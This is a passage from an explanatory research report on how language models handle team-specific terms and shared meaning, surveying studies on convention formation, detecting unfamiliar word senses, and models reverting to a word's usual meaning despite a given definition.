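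Finally, one organisation may use a term in several ways. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) includes a prompt that lists at least eleven possible expansions of "EP" in French railway documents, among them a public inquiry, a private siding and a project team. The model is instructed to choose none of them if none fits, which allows for a meaning that isn't on the list.

At the manager's firm, sales might count signed contracts while finance counts customers who have paid this quarter. A glossary that records which team uses each definition would help if the assistant knew which team the manager worked in. Even then, a manager in sales might need finance's definition for a report to the board. The assistant would have to ask, but it could use the glossary to ask about two specific definitions.

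## The case that models lack shared meaning with a partner

A glossary can define "Atlas" for an assistant, but some researchers doubt that a model shares the word's meaning with anyone, even when it uses the word correctly. They think current models imitate the language of people who had common ground with each other, but build none with the person they are talking to. If so, an assistant may revert to the database sense of "Atlas" because it never had a stable record of the local one.

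### Facts and word patterns

Worden makes the general argument in *AI and World Models* (2026). He treats common ground as a record of facts that each speaker keeps and updates with every remark. If A tells B "he will come" and Fred is the only man in sight, both take "he" to mean Fred, and both record that A expects Fred.

Worden holds that a language model has no record of common ground because it contains patterns of words and no facts. Those patterns come from text by people who did have common ground, so the model seems to have it too. But it can switch from one apparent common ground to another mid-sentence if the words still sound plausible. Users tend not to notice, because people readily attribute beliefs to anything that can hold a conversation.

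Worden attributes models' invention of facts to this lack of common ground, along with what he describes as their inability to finish a game of chess without breaking the rules. He proposes putting a separate, conventionally engineered program between the user and the model. It would store the facts of the conversation explicitly, compare new messages with them, and start a repair when they conflict.

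Worden argues for all this but measures almost none of it. He reports no chess games and no tests of whether models lose track of shared facts. In the paper's one trial, he gave a geometry problem to several online AI services, and most solved it. He has also built a working computer model of human common ground, which shows that software can keep track of shared facts but doesn't show that language models fail to do so.

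Worden's argument that a language model has no beliefs because nothing happens inside it except digital electronics is also weak. His proposed program would run on digital electronics too, yet he says that it would hold facts. The difference is that engineers could inspect the program and prove that a stored fact stays the same. This is a good reason to trust the program more, but experiments are needed to find out whether a neural network can keep a meaning stable. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) makes the related objection that calling an exchange with an AI a "simulation of conversation" presupposes an account of what conversation is and what it means to simulate an activity.

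### Human, model and mixed pairs

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested this with a version of the tangram game. Both partners saw a grid of 10 figures. One described a figure, the other picked it out, and both then saw whether the choice was right. They swapped roles each turn, and every figure came up five times over 50 turns. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

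They measured accuracy, the length of descriptions, and how consistently a pair described the same figure from one block of 10 turns to the next:

overlap = distinct words in both descriptions / distinct words in either description

If a pair says "leaping dancer, arm raised" and later just "leaping dancer", the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, last block | Overlap, last block |
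|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 | about twice the human figure |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 | 0.30 |

All three kinds of pair improved on all three measures, but in very different ways. People cut their descriptions from about 20 words to 6. The two copies of GPT-5 started with 58-word descriptions and barely shortened them, but their accuracy reached 86% in the second block. Jones and colleagues take this fast rise from a poor start as evidence that the models formed real conventions during the game. The mixed pairs improved slowly and were still wrong about 30% of the time at the end.

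People mostly compared the figures to things, as in "the ice skater". Pairs of GPT-5 did so in only 5% of their descriptions. The rest described triangles and angles, sometimes with a comparison added. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep its messages very short. Descriptions in mixed pairs became about as short as those in human pairs, and 59% of GPT-5's partners thought it was a person. But mixed pairs were still less accurate and less consistent than human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions.

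That is a smaller problem for an established term. "Atlas is our billing service" explains the name in words the engineer and the assistant already share, so they don't have to see the same thing in an ambiguous shape. The problem could matter more for a name coined during the work, such as "the ugly report", which depends on both partners finding the same report ugly.

Directors generally reused more of a description if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 under its default instructions did not when its partner was a person. An assistant that behaves this way might use an established term like "Atlas" in one reply and "the invoicing platform" in the next, and the engineer might wonder whether these were two systems.

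### The basket experiments

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), reported worse results. It tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In each of four rounds, pairs had to match photographs of 12 baskets, which have no obvious names. One partner gave the descriptions in every round, and both could send as many messages as they liked. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and GPT-5.2 in the two roles.

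Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". When people described baskets to each other, their accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, and they used fewer words each round. Accuracy fell from 92% to 77% when GPT-5.2 was paired with itself. When a person described the baskets to the model, accuracy started lower than in any other group and did not improve. When the model described them to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model kept introducing new words for baskets it had already described, and some people who asked it for clarification eventually gave up.

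This goes further than the results justify. Part of the decline came from the model describing baskets in the wrong order, which is a failure to follow a list. GPT-5.2 also ran with reasoning off. In follow-up games with reasoning on, model pairs scored 92% or 100% in the last round, though the researchers ran each setting no more than twice. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against inferring from failures on particular tasks that a model entirely lacks an ability.

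Researchers from both projects then worked together to explain why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), they had copies of the same model match baskets under two sets of instructions. When told to be informative but concise, GPT-5.5 used about 710 words per round. When told outright to shorten its descriptions from round to round, it used 76% fewer and, by the fifth round, was reusing its earlier words almost exactly, with 97.5% accuracy.

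Accuracy was high under both sets of instructions. The models could look back at images from earlier rounds. They could not do this in the ACL study, which may explain some of the decline there. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the demand for brevity may not explain all of the difference in length.

This is fairly encouraging for someone with an established term. The models did not work out for themselves that a short, stable name would help, but they used one when told to, so the engineer can tell the assistant to call the billing service Atlas. More worryingly, a model in the ACL study sometimes chose the wrong basket for a description that had worked earlier. If an assistant did this with "Atlas", it could misinterpret the name even after agreeing on its meaning.

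Training can also produce short shared names. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer the shortest description that led a listener to the right picture. In games with people, its messages became up to 41% shorter, while listeners' success rose by about 15%. When the researchers rewarded success alone, messages grew 7% longer. Current assistants may therefore rarely settle on such names with users partly because developers have not rewarded them for doing so.

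### Removing the shared history

Two people can use the same words without having agreed on them. If a figure looks like a dinosaur, two strangers may well both call it "the dinosaur", and a simple count of shared words would make this look like agreement.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, dealt with this by making artificial pairs. Using records of tangram games from 42 human pairs and 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, they matched a round from one pair with a round in which a different pair described the same figure at about the same stage. The two speakers in an artificial pair had both practised describing the figure, but never with each other. If real pairs shared much more wording than artificial pairs, their history together would be the likely reason.

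About one in five turns in real human pairs contained wording that the partners shared, but such turns were rare in artificial pairs, whose members had never talked to each other. For GPT-5 agents, the figures were 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones, so they used the same words whether or not they had talked to each other.

This makes high overlap poor evidence of a pact, including the overlap that Jones and colleagues found between copies of GPT-5. Their accuracy result is better evidence, because two copies of a model have the same habits from the start, yet these pairs got nearly half of the first block wrong before they improved.

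The control also doesn't prove that the agents ignored their shared history. Their turns were about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two turns would share some wording, and a measure already at 98% has little room to rise. Real agent pairs scored slightly higher than artificial ones on a measure of how much wording partners reused over time. The agents also had fewer chances to settle on names, since they discussed each figure 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

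A team's established term doesn't need to be specific to one partner. Everyone on the billing team uses "Atlas" in the same sense, so the assistant should too, whichever engineer it is helping. The result is more concerning for firms that have one agent check another's work. Two copies of a model could agree that "Atlas" means the database just because they share that default sense.

In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) tested models' understanding instead. Four open models read descriptions from human tangram games and guessed which of 12 figures each description referred to. When they also saw earlier turns from the same game, with the right answers, their accuracy rose to about 80%. With earlier turns from other groups' games, it was 30% to 50%. Accuracy was also low when the researchers removed only the earlier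 turns about the figure in question. The models had therefore learned what that group called that figure, which is close to what an assistant must do with a name a team already uses.

### Recording a meaning without a pact

Someone who thinks assistants can handle local terms could accept most of these findings. The engineer needs the assistant to look at the billing service when Atlas is slow, not to negotiate names as a human partner would. Zeng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both distinguish conventions from pacts, and by that distinction "Atlas" is a convention because the team used it before the assistant arrived. The assistant can learn it from a stored vocabulary.

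The record can be simple. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) treats the relevant common ground as statements of the form "when I say r, I mean object o". For the engineer, r is "Atlas" and o is the billing service. Worden's proposed program would also store such facts, so the sceptic's remedy overlaps with the defender's reply. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) also question whether mutual knowledge is a sensible aim for people and language models. In their puzzle task, people began using the identification numbers that GPT-4.1 had introduced for the pieces.

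An assistant's record of what a term means may also need to include who uses it that way. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, had models play a game in which a good clue is one that only some of the other players understand. GPT-5 and one other player had read the same stories. GPT-5 referred to the stories in 93% of its clues when the researchers told it this, but in only 20% when it had to work this out for itself. So an entry for "Atlas" should include both what the name refers to and the fact that the billing team uses it.

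The user also needs to see which meaning the assistant has recorded. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley showed people recorded puzzle games in which the model often just repeated the instruction it had received. People who saw only its usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves. This fell to 36% when the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and an expression of doubt on the wrong moves. Similarly, if an assistant only repeats the word "Atlas", the engineer can't tell which meaning it has recorded.

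The sceptics have a stronger case when a term has to cover new examples. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) had 151 pairs of people agree on descriptions for a set of tangrams. Afterwards, partners' descriptions of similar figures they had never discussed were also slightly more alike than before. Agreeing on descriptions had apparently led partners to see the figures a little more similarly.

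"Active customer" has to be applied to new cases, unlike "Atlas", which names one system. Suppose the manager asks about a client who signed a contract and then suspended it. The glossary defines the term only as "has a signed contract", so this client would count as active, which may be wrong. Colleagues who have dealt with such clients together may agree on the answer without having written it down.

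## Whether a model can notice an unfamiliar use of a familiar word

An assistant that doesn't suspect "Atlas" has an unusual meaning won't ask about it, search for it or say how it interpreted it. People who want assistants to infer meanings and proceed expect a capable model to notice when a user's word has an unusual meaning. Those who would check every word against a glossary prefer not to rely on this ability. Their disagreement is partly a factual one about whether a model can notice an unusual use that nobody has pointed out.

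A model might notice that a name is unfamiliar, that a word's usual meaning fits the sentence badly, or that its reading changes when it interprets the same request several times. Otherwise, a later message might make no sense on the reading it has adopted. Researchers have tested all of these signs, though seldom with a team's private vocabulary.

### Whether the name is familiar

The best evidence about familiarity comes from inside the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers train to break a language model's internal state into simpler parts. The state at any word is a long list of numbers that means little to a human reader. The autoencoder rewrites it as

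state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of possible states, and each a is the strength of that direction at this word. The autoencoder has a very large number of directions, but its training penalises it for using many at once, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one word. The few directions with nonzero a's often correspond to something a person can recognise.

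Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each direction, they then computed

separation = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

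and the reverse, to find directions that mark known names. Some directions were active almost exclusively on one group, and this held for all four types of name. One of them responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Another responded to the real player, film and song. The researchers found similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers also steered the model, which means they changed its behaviour by adding a multiple of one direction to its internal state. With the "unknown" direction added, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. With the "known" direction added, it invented facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. Without steering, it had said it couldn't discuss him. The "unknown" direction also reduced attention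 to the name in later parts of the model, which normally retrieve the facts.

The added amounts were about twice the size of the state. An addition that large might change a model's answers through a direction that normally has little effect on them, so steering alone can't show that the model normally uses the direction. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) applies this distinction to the same two directions. Another of the 2024 experiments gives better evidence. Ferrando and colleagues altered the model so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction, and its refusals fell sharply.

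In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, and features that responded to known names switched this default off. The researchers suggested that many invented answers arise when the default is switched off for a name the model has little information about.

A mechanism like this would work well for Zembrik but would do harm with Atlas. The model can recall a great deal about the database of that name, so the features for known names should respond strongly and remove any tendency to hold back. They would do this even though the engineer means a different Atlas, because they track only whether the model can recall something by that name.

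Familiarity is also an imperfect way to tell invented names from real ones. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of invented names. Familiarity doesn't guarantee knowledge either. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that the internal activity of a family of Polish models separated familiar athletes from unfamiliar ones. Yet the model at one end of the size range was reliable about none of 42 familiar athletes, and the model at the other end was reliable about only 19.

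### Whether the word fits its sentence

The rest of a question can show which meaning of a familiar name the user intends. Someone who asks for Apple's founding year probably means the company, not the fruit. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested whether models use such clues. They chose 49 names, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon and Boeing, that belong both to a company and to something else. They checked that six models could describe both meanings, then asked for a property that suited only one, such as a founding year, a speed or a date of birth. They scored only whether the answer used the right meaning, not whether its facts were correct.

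Sedova and colleagues also worked out which reading each model preferred, by having it sort the names into groups without further guidance. These are the average shares of answers with the right reading:

| Request | Model's preferred reading was right | Other reading was right |
|---|---|---|
| "Provide the founding year for Apple" | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| "Provide the founding year for company Apple" | 99.0% | 85.1% |

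The models therefore did worse when the less usual reading was right, even if the request named the type of thing. GPT-4o, the best of the six overall, scored 94% on preferred readings and 84% on the others when the request gave only the property. The models' preferences largely matched popularity, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia page views.

When the researchers asked for the gender of Amazon, the model Mixtral replied that Amazon is a company and so has no gender. When they asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", it answered, "I'm sorry for any confusion, but Boeing is not a person". In both cases the model noticed that its reading didn't fit, but it treated the request as confused and kept the reading. An assistant could make the same mistake with the engineer's Atlas, for instance by explaining that a database doesn't send invoices.

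All six models are now old, and a later test suggests that models have become much better at using weak clues. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real personal names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into five short passages that suited either a person or a thing, and told models to pick out personal information. In one passage, someone finds traces of Adomite at a work site and then mentions a culprit. Popular models took Adomite for a substance, but no such substance exists. Adomite is a real surname, one letter different from the mineral adamite.

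Nearly all the models found at least 96% of common American first names in such passages. GPT-5 found 72% of the unusual names, but only 12% of those that resembled minerals. GPT-5-mini found 86% of the unusual names. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised about two-thirds of a selection of names that models often missed, and also labelled 40% of the non-human names as names of people.

These names are more like Zembrik than Atlas, because nothing else has exactly the same name. They show how a model may give a new word the meaning of a similar, familiar word. "Michael Joordan", also one letter away from a familiar name, still activated the direction for unknown names in Gemma. So a model might internally represent a name as new and still read it as the familiar one, though this is only a possibility because the two studies used different models and tasks.

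Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider whether any unusual phrase might be a name raised its score from 78% to 82%, and adding an example about a woman called Italys raised it to 95%. The newer Gemini 3.0 models scored 92–93%, and Pham and colleagues say they now need to update their benchmark to keep up.

But every model in that test had been told to look for names, and the engineer gives no such instruction. Even a better model can't detect an unusual meaning when the whole message makes sense as one about a database. It should do better with the warehouse's "orphans", as long as it doesn't just decide that the user is confused.

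### Whether repeated readings disagree

A model's answers vary a little each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. If a request has several plausible meanings, repeated answers may adopt different ones. Semantic entropy measures this variation. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes the usual method. A program collects several answers to the same question and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes

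H = −Σ p × log p

where p is each group's share of the answers. If every answer means the same thing, H is 0.

Suppose an assistant interprets the manager's question ten times. In six interpretations, an active customer is anyone who bought something in the past year; in three, anyone who did so in the past 90 days; and in one, anyone with a contract. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.90. The highest possible value for three groups is about 1.10, so this would be a clear sign that the meaning of "active" is unsettled.

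The program has to compare interpretations rather than results. If all ten answers were bare numbers, it might detect that they differed but not why. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) supports comparing interpretations. It tested several ways of scoring clarifications that a model generated for questions from AmbigQA, a collection used to test ambiguity. Each score is the percentage chance that a method ranks an ambiguous question above a clear one, so guessing gives 50. Counting the clarifications scored 62.0. Grouping them into distinct interpretations and giving less weight to the unlikely ones scored 67.0, which still leaves many mistakes.

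The signal is also a weak predictor of where people would disagree. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) measured the entropy of a model's explanations for the marks it gave to students' answers, and used it to predict disagreement between human graders. The entropy measure scored 59.8 on the same scale. The graders disagreed noticeably about one science answer for which the entropy was zero.

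A model that makes the same mistake every time will also have zero entropy. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that a small model misclassified "bug" in a software context, and that its entropy was low. The researchers conclude that high entropy tends to indicate real ambiguity, while low entropy shows only that the model is confident.

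With Atlas, taking more samples is an expensive remedy. If each answer has a probability q of adopting some meaning other than the database, the chance that at least one of k independent answers does so is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each answer has a 2% chance of dissenting, as in the earlier Atlas example, ten answers would include a dissenting one only 18% of the time. A 90% chance would take 114 answers, and the dissenting answer might still be about a book of maps rather than what the user meant.

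*Evaluating Escalation Signals* also records the probability the model assigned to its own words, which could in principle reveal uncertainty even when its answers all agree. *CLAIM* (2026) instead compares the answers of several different models. This should help when one model has an odd habit, but probably not with "Atlas", because the models are likely to share a default sense of the word.

### Whether the conversation still makes sense

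A wrong reading that fits the opening message may not fit later ones. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* tested whether models can recognise such misunderstandings in other people's conversations. It used 200 text chats in which one person helped another with Ubuntu. Three computer science students marked every passage where the two people's different assumptions disrupted the conversation, and found 266.

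GPT-4o read each whole chat and listed the stretches it classified as showing this kind of trouble. When any overlap with a marked stretch counted as a success, it found 71% of the marked stretches, and 40% of the stretches it listed were correct. Its F1 score, which is high only when both figures are high, was 51%. The F1 score fell to 22% when the researchers also scored how closely the stretches overlapped.

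GPT-4o's scores, though low, were within the range of agreement between the students. Pairs of students agreed with an average F1 of between 44% and 66% on the more lenient measure and between 14% and 26% on the stricter one, so people also find this task hard to do consistently.

The model did somewhat better when one of the people had already said that something was wrong. The researchers looked more closely at 70 of the chats and marked where someone had explicitly asked for a repair, as in "sorry im not familiar with manf. drivers". Such requests were present in 77% of the cases the model caught and 65% of those it missed.

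In one of the harder cases, a helper suggested that someone "try" a command, and that person took "try" to be part of the command. Seven turns later, an error message showed that there was no command called "try". GPT-4o identified the right part of the chat but missed the cause of the problem. Its explanations were better overall, and two Linux experts judged that only 8% of a sample of them missed the cause altogether.

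GPT-4o's task was easier than an assistant's because it could read the end of the chat before judging the middle, and because it was reviewing other people's misunderstandings. An assistant that has mistaken Atlas for a database has to detect its own error while the conversation is still going on. Like the counts of repairs in everyday talk, the students' marks could cover only misunderstandings that had become apparent in the conversation.

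### Disagreements that leave no trace

In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that end in apparent agreement. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it", and the engineer agrees, with no sign of a problem in the transcript. The lead means an old codebase written for Lua-Torch, but the engineer spends the week preparing for PyTorch, its well-known modern relative.

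Real transcripts of this kind don't come with a list of what was misunderstood, so the researchers generated their own transcripts. They had GPT-5.4 invent two colleagues with different assumptions and then write a meeting in which neither states them. The test set has 300 of these meetings, each with at least one term that the two colleagues use to mean different things.

When the researchers asked models directly to list the hidden disagreements, the best F1 was 34%. They then had each model write multiple-choice questions about the meeting, which the participants, played by another model, answered separately. Different answers to the same question revealed a disagreement. All nine models improved with this method, by 13.5 points on average, and GPT-5.4 did best with 49.5%.

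Lack of information explains most of the remaining errors. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 what each participant privately wanted and assumed, its F1 rose to 82%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 28% to 76%, well above what any model achieved without this information. The information also made the task far easier, because the disagreements arose from those assumptions. Still, the result supports giving models local knowledge over waiting for more capable ones.

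Looking for ambiguous words was a poor substitute. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of only 9.7% when it had to choose the four most ambiguous expressions in a meeting and write questions about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.9%, mainly because it wrote better answer options, as it was only slightly better at choosing the expressions. GPT-5.4 often listed general senses of a word, so both participants' meanings fell under the same option. For example, if a question about Atlas offered "a software system", "a book of maps" and "a Greek Titan", the engineer and the assistant would both choose the software system, even though they meant different things.

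The method also worked on real people, in 18 working meetings with 43 participants. The participants answered the questions separately and then judged whether each difference was genuine and had gone unmentioned. A small model that the researchers had trained for the task found 2.89 such disagreements per meeting, and GPT-5.4 found 1.89. Three detectors together found 87 distinct ones. About 18% of the validated disagreements concerned the meaning of a term, or a little under one per meeting. Another 32% concerned the standard for deciding whether a goal had been met, which is often what people disagree about when they use a term like "active customer".

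These figures give at least a rough lower bound on how much people miss in work meetings. They may include some differences that the questions created, since a detailed question can make people take positions on something they had never considered. The sample of meetings was also small, and the models had again been told that there might be something to find.

### Finding a group's words and defining them

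*IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models can recognise a group's private words and whether they can define them, using posts from a misogynist forum and a white supremacist forum. Experts judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum and confirmed 1,401 as in-group language on the misogynist forum and 399 on the white supremacist one.

Seven models then classified each word as in-group language or not. The best F1 scores were 80% for the misogynist forum and 64% for the white supremacist one, both from Llama 3.3. Results were broadly similar when the models had to find the words within a post. The higher score depended heavily on spelling, because members of the misogynist forum coin many words from the same few parts. Without those words, the best score for that forum fell to 71%.

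Llama 3.3 also defined confirmed in-group words, and experts checked its definitions. Given only the word and a short explanation of in-group language, it defined 45% of the misogynist forum's words correctly. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word, it defined 90% correctly. With the same help, it defined only 74% of the other forum's words correctly, perhaps because that forum's members rely more on acronyms and symbols.

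Example posts helped much less with detection. They made most models label more words as in-group language, whether or not the label was right. Showing an assistant how a team uses a word may therefore teach it the meaning well without helping it much to notice that the use is unfamiliar.

Even when asked to define a familiar word, the model often got it wrong if it had little context, although the prompt had told it to expect a group's own meaning. "Fob", for example, can be part of a key ring or an insult for immigrants. "Apache" has a coded use on these forums, but all ten posts supplied for it were about real helicopters. A search of a team's files for "Atlas" could likewise return only passages that use the word in another sense.

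### Which cases each signal can catch

The table applies these results to the report's four kinds of case. The entries are inferences from the studies, which mostly used public names and ordinary words.

| Signal | New name (Zembrik) | Name collision (Atlas) | Familiar word, different sense (orphan) | Familiar term, different boundary (active customer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name is unfamiliar | Usually catches it | Falsely reassures | Falsely reassures | Falsely reassures |
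| The usual meaning fits badly | May help, unless the name resembles a known one | Only if the sentence is odd for the well-known thing | Often catches it | Rarely catches it |
| Repeated readings disagree | Often, if the guesses vary | Rarely catches it | Sometimes, if the context is odd | The most promising signal |
| Later messages stop making sense | Catches a bad guess | Often catches it, but late | Often catches it | Rarely, since most of the details still fit |

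A misreading of "active customer" is hard to spot, but a program that compared ten readings of the manager's question could find that they defined the term differently before anyone saw a number. The model wouldn't have to suspect a problem first, but someone would have to decide to run the comparison on a request that looks complete.

Atlas is harder because the database is so much better known than the billing service that most of the signals fail. The name seems familiar, the sentence seems normal and the repeated readings agree. Because these signals fail for the same reason, combining all three would give an assistant little more protection than using any one alone. The assistant would have to wait for the engineer to mention something a database doesn't do, or find the name in the team's own files.

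## Whether a model keeps to a local meaning it has been given

Suppose the assistant searches the team's files and finds a page that begins "Atlas is our billing service". The definition is now in its prompt, along with the engineer's question, but what the model learned about the Atlas database in training still affects its predictions. The assistant may treat Atlas as the billing service for the rest of the job, or it may go back to treating it as the database.

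### How strongly the usual meaning competes

In the Stroop task, people see a word such as "red" in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink. They are slower than they would be with a neutral word, because the meaning of "red" competes with the right answer. Wang built a version of this task for language models in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (June 2026).

In the main example, the prompt says that a document's glossary defines "doctor" as "forest". It then asks the model, using only that glossary, for a word related to "doctor". The target is the word that fits the new definition, "forest". The distractor is a word that fits the usual meaning, in this case "hospital". The model's preference between them is

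S = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

with natural logarithms, so S is positive when the model favours the target.

This score alone doesn't isolate the effect of the usual meaning, because a model might favour "forest" or "hospital" for other reasons, such as how common each word is. Wang therefore wrote neutral versions of the prompt, with a word that has few associations, such as "class", in place of "doctor" in both the definition and the question. The target and distractor stayed the same. Then

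interference = neutral score − conflict score

where the conflict score is the one from the "doctor" prompt. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, the neutral score averaged about 16.64 over six neutral words and the conflict score was about 8.03. The interference was 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61.

A score of 8.03 means that the model gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", since e^8.03 is roughly 3,000. In the neutral prompts, the ratio was about 17 million. The usual meaning of "doctor" therefore reduced the ratio by a factor of more than 5,000, but the right word was still so much more likely that someone who saw only the answers would have noticed no difference.

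Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four wordings, on 11 model settings. These were six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, five of them both before and after training to follow instructions. Average interference was positive in all 11, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. In terms of ratios, the usual meaning reduced the preference for the target by a factor of about 4 to 15. The size of the effect depended on the kind of redefinition:

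| Kind of redefinition | Example | Distractor | Average interference | Share of cases with interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 70% |
| Unrelated word | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 92% |
| Another sense or named thing | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 86% |
| Technical sense | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 84% |

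The figure for opposites may be low partly because the question called for a synonym, while the questions for the other three kinds called for a related word.

Wang also measured how strongly each model associated the word with the distractor when the prompt contained no definition, and found that stronger associations went with more interference. After adjusting for other differences between words and models, each extra unit of ordinary preference for the distractor added about 0.11 units of interference. The figure was between 0.15 and 0.20 for every kind of distractor except opposites, which showed no clear link. The effect is modest. If a model ordinarily preferred one distractor by ten units more than another, a factor of about 22,000, the expected increase in interference would be only 1.5 to 2 units.

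In the same analysis, larger models and models trained to follow instructions had less interference. The results are good evidence that a word's usual meaning can stay active after the word is redefined, but they probably overstate how much this matters in a current assistant.

### Restoring the preference for the new meaning

Wang then transplanted internal states from a neutral run into a run with interference to find out which ones could restore the preference that interference had reduced. Scott and colleagues tried the same method, called activation patching, on "mouse".

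Consider the prompt "In this game, small means big", followed by a question asking for a synonym of "small". The experiment copied the model's state from the neutral run at up to three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning ("big"), and the word in the question. It measured

recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

where the margin is the model's preference for the target over the distractor. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole loss.

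Patching all three positions gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06 in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Patching only the best pair of positions at the same layer gave 0.59 to 0.89. That pair was always the two occurrences of the defined word, which isn't surprising, because only those words differ between the two prompts.

The third position, the word "big", is more informative. It appears in both prompts, but the model's internal state at that position depends on which word "big" defines. When Wang took this one state from a different test item, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery was below zero in every model. This patch still made the distractor less likely, by at least as much as the successful patch did, but it also made the target far less likely.

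Weakening the usual meaning was therefore not enough, because the model also had to keep its support for the new one. This suggests that, in a prompt, clearly stating what Atlas is may matter more than telling the model to forget the database. The evidence is limited, because the experiment tested only opposites, and only in very small models. The state from another item also usually came from a different word, which may have caused some of the damage.

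### When the answer reverts too

In *When Models Ignore Definitions* (February 2026), Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues gave 30 short logic and circuit problems to three much stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and examined their complete answers. Some problems redefined a symbol or component. Others were ambiguous, lacked information, contained a contradiction or could lead the model to answer a different question. Depending on the problem, the right response was to solve it or to point out what was wrong with it.

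Claude and ChatGPT each scored 90% overall, and Gemini scored 80%. On the problems with redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT each scored 86% and Gemini scored 71%. These percentages match only one wrong answer out of seven for Claude and ChatGPT, and two for Gemini.

One problem redefined AB, which normally means "A and B", as A + B, where the plus sign means "or". It then asked the models to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the usual definition, the answer is B. Under the one in the prompt, the expression becomes

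(A + B) + (A′ + B) = 1

because either A or A′ must be true. Claude applied the new definition, while ChatGPT and Gemini ignored it and answered B. Thota and colleagues call this semantic override, which is a reversion within a single answer.

Claude failed differently. The prompt described a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude rejected this description and used the standard definition. The researchers classify this as semantic override too, but it is much less harmful to a user, who can see that Claude has refused the definition and can either insist on it or say it was a mistake. If a model simply answers B, the user may not realise that it ignored the definition.

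The researchers sorted errors into five types:

| Error type | What the model does | Share of errors: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | Uses the usual meaning despite a redefinition | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Assumption injection | Fills in a missing detail without saying so | 0%, 0%, 33% |
| Constraint dropping | Loses a condition during the working | 0%, 33%, 17% |
| Task misread | Answers a different question | 0%, 0%, 17% |
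| Non-sequitur generalisation | Brings in a framework nobody asked for | 0%, 0%, 0% |

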